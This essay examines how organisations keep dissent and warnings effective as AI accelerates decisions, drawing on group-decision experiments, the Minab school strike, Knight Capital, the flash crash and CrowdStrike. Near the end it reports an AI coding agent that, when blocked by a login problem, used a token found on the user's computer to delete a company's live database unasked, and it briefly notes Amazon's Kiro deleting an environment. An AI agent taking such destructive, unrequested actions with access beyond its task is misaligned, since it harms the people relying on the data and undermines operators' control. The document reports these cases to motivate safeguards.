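Written dissent suits slower decisions. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with an official position can file a formal opinion, which a panel then reviews. Because the review may take months, a similar process could challenge the rule software uses to pick suppliers, but not an order due the same day. For urgent decisions, filing a dissent has to pause the decision immediately. One paragraph should be enough to state the fact in doubt, the harm that could result and the check that would settle the question. Anonymity offers limited protection,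 because in a small team an unusual opinion often reveals its author.

No direct field evidence shows whether any of these devices keeps people dissenting once AI has sped up an organisation's decisions. They come from settings where people could usually see the hazard, but a buyer looking at a well-written file may not realise there is anything to stop.

### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

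The named challenger is a version of the devil's advocate, someone who argues against a proposal because the group has asked them to. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that playing this role could replace real disagreement. In an experiment published in 2001, Nemeth and colleagues compared sincere dissenters with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group did not know, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. Sincere dissenters led the others to produce more and better solutions than any of the three, even the advocate who believed the argument, perhaps because the others could treat the argument as a performance. A related study found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more support for the view they already held.

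These experiments counted ideas and arguments in temporary groups, so they do not show that firms with devil's advocates make worse decisions. A 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy improved decisions compared with simply taking an expert's recommendation. A firm should therefore first ask who really disagrees and give that person the challenger's ten minutes, assigning the role only when nobody does.

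A language model can play devil's advocate with little effort and without the career risk a person might face. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in 24 groups. Each group had three people in senior roles and one in a junior role who preferred a different option. In one condition, the AI posted its own counterarguments every eight turns. In another, the junior could also send it private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. The table gives the juniors' average ratings.

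| Junior's rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors were happier when the AI made its own arguments, although they felt no safer. When it relayed their objections, they felt less safe and more ignored. Seniors admitted discounting what the AI wrote, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Anonymity was meant to protect the juniors, but it also meant their objections lacked the weight of a colleague's opinion. Final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80 per cent of the time. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only 24 juniors, all playing a role, but firms still have good reason not to use AI to relay objections from nervous staff.

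An AI critic can also be tiring. One junior in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) thought it better to decide without the AI if the outcome would be the same, because that took less energy. The paper hypothesises that moderate challenge may improve decisions while too much overloads the group.

The best result so far comes from the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues. In two-thirds of the 138 groups, an AI that did not know the right answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. Of these groups, 57 per cent unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 33 per cent of the others. It made no difference whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately, but people preferred messages to the whole group.

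The experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the devil's advocate role, because the same AI did all three jobs. Groups with AI were also much more likely to vote unanimously, and the researchers counted a group as correct only if all three members were. Part of the gain may therefore come from more agreement within groups that would otherwise have split. For a firm short of time, it is useful that the AI intervened only when it judged this necessary and that people did not report a heavier mental load.

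### Contradicting an AI, or a manager who relies on one

People who object to a decision may now have to justify departing from an AI's recommendation as well as disagreeing with their boss. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 US workers who used AI in healthcare, finance and management. Doctors expected to overrule the software as part of their job. In the management cases, however, people had to defend departing from the AI's advice but needed little explanation for following it. A recruiting director described the AI's recommendation as the starting point and said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but they show how an AI's advice can become the default without anyone ordering staff to obey it.

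Managers may also punish people for departing from an AI's advice. In a laboratory experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, participants decided whether to follow an AI's recommendation, and others acting as managers set their bonuses. According to a press release on ResponseSource, managers gave smaller bonuses to participants who had departed from the AI's advice, even when doing so had led to a better result. The release gives no sample size or effect size, and a laboratory bonus matters far less to people than their career. If the finding holds in firms, it gives staff a reason to keep quiet, because they can blame the AI if they follow bad advice but are held personally responsible if they reject it.

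Some people avoid information that might oblige them to object. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*, describes an experiment in which people acting as loan officers often chose not to find out why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another. People who skip the explanation are less likely to notice a problem they should raise.

Professionals differ a good deal in how often they overrule software. In one study cited in *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, judges followed a risk tool's recommendation 70 per cent of the time. An audit cited by People Managing People found that, 95 per cent of the time, Spanish police followed a system that scores the risk of repeated domestic violence. Neither figure shows whether people were deferring too much, since people should usually agree with a good tool. Unlike junior buyers, judges also have the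 authority to overrule a tool.

Many objections to an algorithm are mistaken. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that 90 per cent of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent did better. A firm that gave way to every objection might therefore make worse decisions than one that followed the software. An objection should lead to a short pause while someone checks the disputed fact. If the engineer says the valves leaked, someone looks up the test report, and the order goes ahead if she was wrong. Her manager should judge her on whether the doubt was reasonable when she raised it. On large decisions, the manager should ask for reasons from people who accept the AI's advice as well as from those who reject it.

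### Signs that objections are failing

The clearest sign that decisions are moving too fast for dissent is that objections come after the decision. The firm can log when each objection was raised and when the decision became hard to reverse. If staff raised 40 objections in a quarter and 30 came after the order had gone out, they are noticing problems but the process is too fast for them to object in time. A lack of objections is harder to interpret, because either the firm's decisions are good or people have given up objecting. Asking a few staff privately after a bad result whether anyone had seen it coming will often show which is true.

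Other signs appear in ordinary records:

- The number of decisions has tripled since the firm adopted AI, while the number of objections has stayed the same or fallen.
- Nobody has used the right to stop work for a year, or the last person to use it got a worse appraisal.
- The named challenger speaks at every meeting, but no decision has ever changed as a result.
- Staff write long defences when they reject the AI's advice and nothing when they accept it.
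- People raise doubts with one another in private messages during the meeting, but not with the person deciding.
- Written dissents get an acknowledgement but no answer, or arrive so late that they serve mainly to protect their authors from blame.

Any of these can have an innocent explanation. For example, a year without a stopped order may mean the buyers are careful. The firm can find out by running a drill in which a manager proposes a plainly bad order and sees whether anyone stops it, provided the software cannot actually send the order.

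## Getting warnings to the person who decides: military targeting

Noticing an error in time helps little if the person who decides never hears of it or goes ahead anyway. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. An American intelligence analyst had identified the building as a school about seven years earlier, a US official told AP, but the people who prepared the targets did not know.

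### What officials have said, and how many people died

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what is known comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs American operations in the Middle East as head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, a Yeshiva World article that relays Bloomberg's reporting. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In July he conceded that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible, but doubted that any report could be conclusive, according to Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

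By March, unnamed officials had gone further, saying that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Central Command officers had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible. Crust News, a partisan outlet, reports both positions in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), along with the local prosecutor's count of the dead. A letter from US senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), gives a higher total.

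| Origin of the figure | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor, in Crust News | 156, counting an unborn child | 120 |
| Airwars, a group that tracks conflicts, in AP | 157 named, possibly up to 168 | 123 named |
| Iranian state media, in AP | 168 | Not given |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| US senators, in the letter from the Office of Senator Schiff | At least 175 | About 120 |

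Airwars' figure is probably the best, because the group spent months matching names to identities and is not a party to the war. Its figure is also close to the prosecutor's. In both counts, more than three-quarters of the dead were children.

### What happened to the warnings

The school building once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard base next door, but Iran fenced it off and converted it into a school more than a decade ago. Satellite images later showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026).

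In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and a government auditor criticised long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020.

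CNN's sources told Cohen about a different warning, database alerts that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. Citing the same CNN investigation, Reed (2026) reports in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* that commanders had also received messages saying the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted".

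The two accounts can both be true, even though in one the commanders never got the warning and in the other they ignored it. The analyst's note, which identified a particular error, never left the tool. The later alerts did reach commanders, but showed only that the information was old, not what was wrong with it. Linking the databases would have delivered the note, but would not have made anyone act on the alerts.

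The error might also have been caught in target vetting, an optional step in US doctrine in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether it used this step. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip it for the first day of a campaign. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), reviewers would also normally look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours, and can ask for software to compare old and new images if something looks odd. A reviewer who saw only the outdated record would have had little reason to ask. Successive reviewers add little protection if they rely on the same wrong entry, and the same is true of colleagues who all read the same AI draft.

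The timetable left little time to recheck targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. If checking one target against recent evidence takes two hours, which is a guess, checking 1,000 would take 2,000 hours. That would occupy about 42 people round the clock for two days, or one full-time analyst for a year. Since Central Command had compiled its list over decades, much of the time shortage just before the war came from checks that nobody had finished earlier. The attackers also chose when to start the war, so they at least partly set their own deadline.

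### The dispute over the cause

Bloomberg reported in October that the unpublished inquiry blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and overreliance on AI, according to Crust News. The military planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one screen and can cut hours or days of planning to minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check that a target is legitimate. Other analysts fear that automation bias will turn human approval into a formality.

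Critics also blame staff cuts. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the administration ended a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, senators say that civilian-harm staff at the regional commands fell by more than 90 per cent. Wes Bryant, who worked in a Pentagon office for protecting civilians, told AP that cuts stopped the office from updating its lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. By his account, the lists were already out of date before the cuts.

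Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, however, told Albergotti that people were at fault for missing changes in the images or failing to enter them in the database. AI could have caught the error by comparing images or searching the internet. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials quoted by The New York Times in March also thought new technology was an unlikely cause and spoke of "human error in wartime". According to The Yeshiva World, Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders decide whether to strike.

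Accounts differ on AI's part in choosing the first day's targets. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's model Claude, which then ran inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 of them. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which language models scan and summarise documents. He thinks the Minab base was probably on the old, human-made list. No public evidence settles whether AI selected this site.

Analysts had failed to correct the record since at least 2019, years before Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. But AI-assisted planning increased the number of old records that the military could act on in a day. Suppose that one record in a thousand is badly wrong. A campaign that strikes 50 targets a day would act on a bad record about once every 20 days, and planners could stop to recheck the list after the first one. At 1,000 targets a day, it would act on about one a day. The United States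 struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, which at that invented rate would include about 13 such errors.

AI could have found the school if someone had asked it to look. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that merely copies existing tasks "can speed up that type of error". The most likely explanation is that people left a wrong record in place and the rush to produce targets removed the remaining chances to notice it.

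### What Central Command changed, and where the inquiry stands

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff use more public information and must follow stricter rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. Maven still cannot correct the official database, so if analysts resolve a flag without correcting the database themselves, the next person to consult it will find the old error.

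The military has been slower to share what it learned. Analysts normally assess a notable strike in three stages. The first two were complete within a week and indicated that the United States had hit the school. By early July nobody had ordered the third, a full review of the intelligence. Sources told Cohen that Central Command had also shared what investigators learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, although it could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that the two could not run at the same time.

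One of Cohen's sources suspected another motive for the missing review. A year earlier, a third-stage review had angered the White House by contradicting Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The head of the agency that wrote it later lost his job. Whether or not this explains the missing review, an analyst who saw what happened could reasonably conclude that reporting unwelcome findings is dangerous.

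An officer from outside Central Command submitted the inquiry's report in April. In October, Bloomberg reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers planned to delay its release until after the midterm elections of 3 November. It was still unpublished on 26 November. WOKV reports that senators had put a clause in the annual defence bill to withhold much of the travel money for Hegseth's office until Congress gets the investigation. By contrast, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details less than a month after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

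### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Organisations lost warnings in this way long before modern AI. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew.

The crew had about seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the launch of the missiles. According to the US Navy's investigation, the ship's system recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. Yet crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and one linked it to a military code. Someone called out that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged this. A sailor looked for the flight in an airline timetable but missed it. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an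 attack had led the crew to misread the data. The correct altitude was available throughout, but the captain was relying on what people told him.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet that its system had classified as a missile, killing both airmen. The British board of inquiry found that the jet's identification equipment had probably failed and that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Their unit was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so they could not see the wider air picture, which would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. The board also thought the system would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, because its path was changing. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats and had done little to prepare them for false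 alarms. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy jet that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing its pilot.

Like officers who have had to judge nuclear false alarms, these crews believed that waiting might kill them. A rule that every doubt stops the action would be dangerous in that position, so the organisation has to prepare beforehand by making the evidence against an attack as easy to see as the evidence for one, and by training crews on false alarms. At Minab the target was a building that would still have been there the next day, so waiting to check it would probably have done the military little harm.

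### How caveats disappear between analysis and decision

Linked records would not help a decision-maker who reads only a summary that leaves out the doubts. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls the gradual loss of such doubts "qualification attrition". In Hill's example, an analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the recommendation. Nobody makes an obvious mistake, but the executive cannot see the assumptions and disagreements that should have affected the choice.

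The same could easily happen to a valve file. The buyer writes, "The safety certificate appears valid, but our copy is from 2019 and the supplier has since moved its factory." The AI shortens this to "Certificate valid (2019)," and the slide for the head of purchasing reads "Certified." Each version fairly summarises the one before, but the slide gives her no reason to call the certifying body.

A simple calculation, which is not Hill's, shows how quickly such losses add up. If a caveat survives each rewriting with probability q, independently of the others, its chance of surviving n rewritings is:

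Chance that the caveat reaches the decider = qⁿ

If a caveat has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each rewriting, it survives three rewritings about 51 per cent of the time. If AI summaries add two more, that falls to about 33 per cent. If the firm instead copies caveats word for word into a fixed field, and this works 98 per cent of the time at each step, they survive all five steps about 90 per cent of the time.

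Hill argues that one page can keep a decisive doubt that a hundred pages might bury, so shortening is not itself the problem. A more explainable AI would not stop doubts from being lost either, because a manager can still leave a doubt that the AI states clearly out of the briefing. Hill's paper is theoretical and has no data, so it cannot show how often caveats disappear or whether AI makes this worse. An AI told to preserve every stated doubt might do so more reliably than a tired manager. The theory also does not quite fit the press accounts of Minab, where one warning never entered the chain and commanders reportedly overrode the other.

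### A procedure for carrying warnings

The procedure starts with dates. Every item of evidence should show when someone last observed the fact, separately from when someone last opened or approved the record. Otherwise, repeated reviews can make an old record look fresh, as may have happened with the Minab entry. Age matters because small yearly changes accumulate:

Chance that an entry is out of date = 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ

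Here r is the chance that the fact changes in a given year, and t is the entry's age in years. If 3 per cent of suppliers lose their certificate each year, a one-year-old entry has a 3 per cent chance of being wrong and a seven-year-old entry 19 per cent. The valve firm can therefore recheck the oldest entries first and set an age after which software may not rely on an entry.

Every summary needs a fixed place for caveats. Each caveat should appear in the words of the person who raised it, with that person's name so that the decision-maker can call and ask about it. The AI may shorten everything else. The summary should also say what check would settle each caveat. "Ask the certifying body whether the new factory is covered" is more useful to a busy manager than "some uncertainty remains".

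Linking the records is partly a technical job. When the engineer enters a note about a leak in the maintenance system, it should automatically appear on the supplier's entry in the purchasing system. AI can help by comparing entries with one another and with public sources, and passing any conflict to a person, much as some targeting experts have suggested to the Los Angeles Times. Someone must then be responsible for correcting the main record, and the warning should stay open until they do.

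An unresolved warning should also block the action. The laws of war already contain a similar rule. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one (Human Rights Watch, 2026). In an office, the software would not send the order until someone had recorded how they resolved the doubt. A senior manager could override the block, but only by signing for that one order and writing down why it could not wait. Nobody should be able to clear a batch at once, because the reason for hurrying one order may not apply to the others.

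If half the entries in a database are old, a rule that blocks every action with an open warning would stop half the work, and staff would soon find a way around it. The firm should therefore block only actions that are hard to reverse or could do serious harm, and let minor orders, such as a box of washers, go through with the warning attached. It should also count how many orders went out with a warning still open. If that number rises each time a deadline approaches, managers are treating the block as a formality.

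When an error gets through, the people still making similar decisions need to know at once, before any inquiry has settled who was to blame. If a valve leaks because a firm relied on an outdated certificate, the firm should search that day for every other order that relied on a certificate of the same age.

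## Stopping errors that spread faster than people can follow: automated trading and software updates

A warning can reach the right person within a minute and still come too late if software has acted thousands of times by then. In August 2012 a faulty program at the American trading firm Knight Capital made about 1,500 unwanted trades a second. Checking 45 minutes of those trades at one a second, without a break, would have taken one person 46 days. At that speed nobody can approve or interrupt each action, so people can only test the program before it runs, limit what it may do, and make sure they can stop it quickly.

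### Calculating the time to stop

Time to stop is the time from an error's first effect until its effects are halted. If an error does damage at a steady rate, then:

Loss = loss per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to carry out the stop)

Suppose the valve firm's purchasing software gets stuck and orders the same $2,000 valve ten times a minute, which costs $20,000 a minute. A buyer checks the orders once an hour, takes 20 minutes to work out what is wrong, and needs another 10 to find someone who can switch the software off. By then, the firm could have ordered $1.8 million of valves. A daily spending limit of $100,000 would stop the software after five minutes, even if nobody had noticed the fault.

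The same formula gives the longest time to stop that a firm can afford:

Longest affordable time to stop = largest tolerable loss ÷ loss per minute

If an error can cause unacceptable losses before people can react, the stop has to be automatic. If the supplier will cancel mistaken orders after a phone call, the loss per minute is small and checking the orders daily may be enough.

### Knight Capital

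Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of its failure is *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) by the SEC, the US securities regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange started a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written code to take part. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. As a result, the flag still started Power Peg on that server.

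Power Peg split a large order into small ones and used a counter to stop when the large order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, after which Power Peg would keep sending small orders even when the large order was complete.

Knight's system sent the first warning at 8:01 that morning, and by the time the market opened at 9:30 it had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

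When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of shares building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to any control that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the shares came from. While the system went on trading, technicians looking for the fault removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started running Power Peg too.

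In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, sold about $3.15 billion of others, and lost more than $460 million.

Knight's losses averaged about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a halt after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. The losses were probably uneven, though, because the attempted repair spread the fault to more servers, and the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight could sell the shares. An early halt might therefore have saved more than this estimate suggests.

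Senior staff noticed the problem almost at once, so Knight spent most of the 45 minutes working out what to do. The SEC found that the firm had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. An automatic limit would have stopped the orders without anyone having to diagnose the fault. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the $2 million limit would have taken about a second to work. A limit that low might also have interrupted normal trading, but a $100 million limit would still have stopped the orders in about 40 seconds.

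The SEC also thought that a second technician could have spotted the missed server. That is probably right, but such a check catches only the mistakes it is designed to find. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks used test data to quote real prices, and it responded by fixing only that system. A rule already required brokers to have automatic limits on their orders, and Knight had concluded in its own compliance review that it complied.

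### The flash crash and trading halts

Automated trading can also go badly wrong when every program does what its owner intended. On 6 May 2010, US share values fell by about $1 trillion in less than half an hour, and most of the losses came in under five minutes. Min and Borch (2022) summarise the official explanation in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*. It starts with a mutual fund selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures whose price follows the S&P 500 share index.

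The fund's program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 1,800 in the next. High-speed trading firms bought the first contracts, then sold them and began trading contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume without bringing in new buyers. The higher volume made the program sell faster as real demand ran out. At 40,000 contracts a minute, it would sell 3,600.

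At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The pause guards against a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next one. According to FIA, the futures industry's trade association, traders can submit new orders during the pause, which the exchange matches against the waiting stop-loss orders.

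Prices steadied after the pause and then recovered. The fund's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so the return of buyers seems to have mattered more than stopping the original seller. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisers thought the pause had worked well, but that a five-second pause might be too short if important news had caused the fall.

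Other evidence from that afternoon is less favourable. The gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but FIA reports that far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before, so another large sale could still have moved prices sharply. The New York Stock Exchange had already paused trading in some shares, but Min and Borch say this did nothing to ease the fall. A pause on one exchange may achieve little while the same shares trade on a dozen others. It is also impossible to know whether buyers would have come back without the five-second pause.

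A halt can even encourage selling if traders see it coming. In January 2016 China suspended a new market-wide halt rule after four trading days. The rule had closed the market early on two of those days. The regulator thought some investors had hurried to sell before a halt made it impossible.

US regulators strengthened their own trading halts after 2010. Most sudden price falls, however, do little lasting damage. Studies cited by Min and Borch estimate that US markets had about fourteen small flash crashes a trading day, many of them largely unnoticed.

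### How careful firms can make a crash worse

Between 2017 and 2020, Min, Borch and their colleagues carried out 189 interviews at 141 trading firms, exchanges, regulators and other institutions. The trading firms usually tested new strategies on past market data and increased the sums at stake gradually. They also had a kill switch, which immediately cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders.

The two researchers did fieldwork at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people whose machine-learning system trades mostly in Chicago. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both undersea cables the firm used to monitor its orders, although they lay far apart to prevent one accident from breaking both. The trading system sat next to the exchange's computers and could have kept trading. Staff followed a procedure they had written beforehand. They tried a slower monitoring tool, judged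 it inadequate and pulled the kill switch. When the cables were working again about twelve hours later, staff checked every order and reviewed how they had responded.

In 2017, Tyler Capital stopped trading because it could no longer monitor its trading properly, before anything had gone wrong. In 2018 it hired a law firm to simulate a disaster, and had to loosen some of its controls to make the disaster possible. But the decision to stop trading took almost 30 minutes, and Knight was ruined in 45. Staff would presumably have acted faster if the system had been losing money. Tyler Capital agreed to let the researchers name it and hoped to set a standard for the industry, so it had reason to present itself well. Min and Borch tried to correct for this by comparing interviews with internal documents and their own observations.

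They also found that such caution can harm the market as a whole. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange's direct data feed ran only about 0.008 seconds late, while its public feed ran more than 20 seconds late for several shares. Many firms check their data by comparing the two feeds. When the feeds disagreed, these firms' programs stopped trading, which was sensible for each firm but left fewer buyers and pushed prices down further. The regulators did not consider these pauses a dominant cause of the crash, but later researchers have argued that they were critical.

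Min and Borch suggest requiring market makers (firms that get benefits from an exchange in return for offering to buy and sell) to stay in the market when it is falling. In London, derivatives market makers had to be present for only half of a normal trading day. A stricter rule would need an exception for real faults, because a firm needs to be able to pull its kill switch when its own system fails.

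A similar problem could arise outside finance. Suppose fifty manufacturers use purchasing software that stops all orders to a supplier when a shared database shows that its safety certificate has expired. If the entry is wrong, the supplier could lose most of its customers in an afternoon. A manufacturer could instead set its software to stop only new orders, and have someone call the certifying body before cancelling existing ones.

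### CrowdStrike and staged release

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8 million Windows computers (TechTarget, *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*). The update contained new rules for detecting attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that this type of rule had 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the software never looked for the missing value. When one of the new rules required a particular value there, the software tried to read the missing value and Windows crashed.

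Manual tests, automated tests, a stress test and four earlier releases had all failed to reveal the mismatch. The program that checked each new rule was also written for 21 values, so it approved the faulty rule. More checks of the same kind would have helped little, because none of the existing ones included a rule that used the last field.

Staged release limits the damage from errors that testing misses. A company sends an update to a small group of computers and watches what happens before sending it to more. CrowdStrike already released its main software this way, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. Detection rules skipped these stages because they were meant to keep up with attackers, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The company withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes. If it had started with 1 per cent of the affected computers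 and gone no further, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million.

Computers that connected after those 78 minutes were safe, so being able to send changes out quickly also limited the harm. But withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that had already crashed, and many had to be fixed by hand. Nearly all of them were working again after about ten days.

Sending an update to a small group of computers first works well for faults that are common and show quickly. The CrowdStrike fault would have shown up in almost any group. A fault that affects one computer in 10,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of appearing among 1,000 computers. It would almost certainly appear among 80,000, though somebody would still have to notice the crash.

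Each stage must also put the change to real use. Knight released its code in stages too, on a few servers a day from 27 July. But the exchange's programme did not start until 1 August, so during those stages Knight received no live orders from it that could have revealed the missed server.

Software vendors can release even an urgent security patch to a small group of users an hour before everyone else, which is long enough to expose a fault that crashes computers within minutes. CrowdStrike now releases detection rules in stages and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

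### AI agents that can delete things

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, whose software runs car-rental businesses, in about nine seconds. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login problem blocked it. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. The volume held the company's live data.

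The agent could do this because it found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the company's account at Railway, which hosted the database. Anyone deleting the volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used a programming interface that deleted it immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface too, according to Abdelwahab's article on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

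PocketOS's founder blamed Railway for not asking for confirmation, while Railway pointed to the token's wide access. Narrower access or a delay would have prevented the loss. A confirmation message would have helped only if the agent could not answer it itself. The disruption lasted 30 hours, but Railway restored the data from separate backups within 30 minutes of the founder reaching its chief executive. Much of that time seems to have been spent reaching someone who knew the backups existed and could use them.

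AI's part in recent failures at Amazon is less clear. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI tool Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" in December 2025, which interrupted a cost-management service for 13 hours, according to Reuters. Amazon blamed badly configured access controls and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. But it began requiring a second person's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

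Amazon's shopping site then had several outages, which managers met to discuss in March 2026. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that someone removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon replied that AI-written code had caused none of the outages. In one case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal web page, evidently without catching the error.

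### Choosing the controls

No single control would have prevented all of these failures. The table compares five that an organisation can combine.

| Control | Who sets it | What a false stop costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit on money, volume or access | The manager who answers for the loss, outside the team running the software | Valid work waits until someone raises the limit | Nothing connects it to the software, or staff keep raising it |
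| Automatic halt | Risk staff and engineers; in a market, the exchange | Lost business, and perhaps a shortage of buyers | It responds to bad data, or many firms halt together |
| Staged release | The supplier, with customers choosing when to install | A good update arrives late and leaves a flaw open | The first group is too small, or does not use the new feature |
| Rollback to an earlier version | The team that owns the software | Useful changes and recent work disappear | The old version is faulty, or the backup went with the original |
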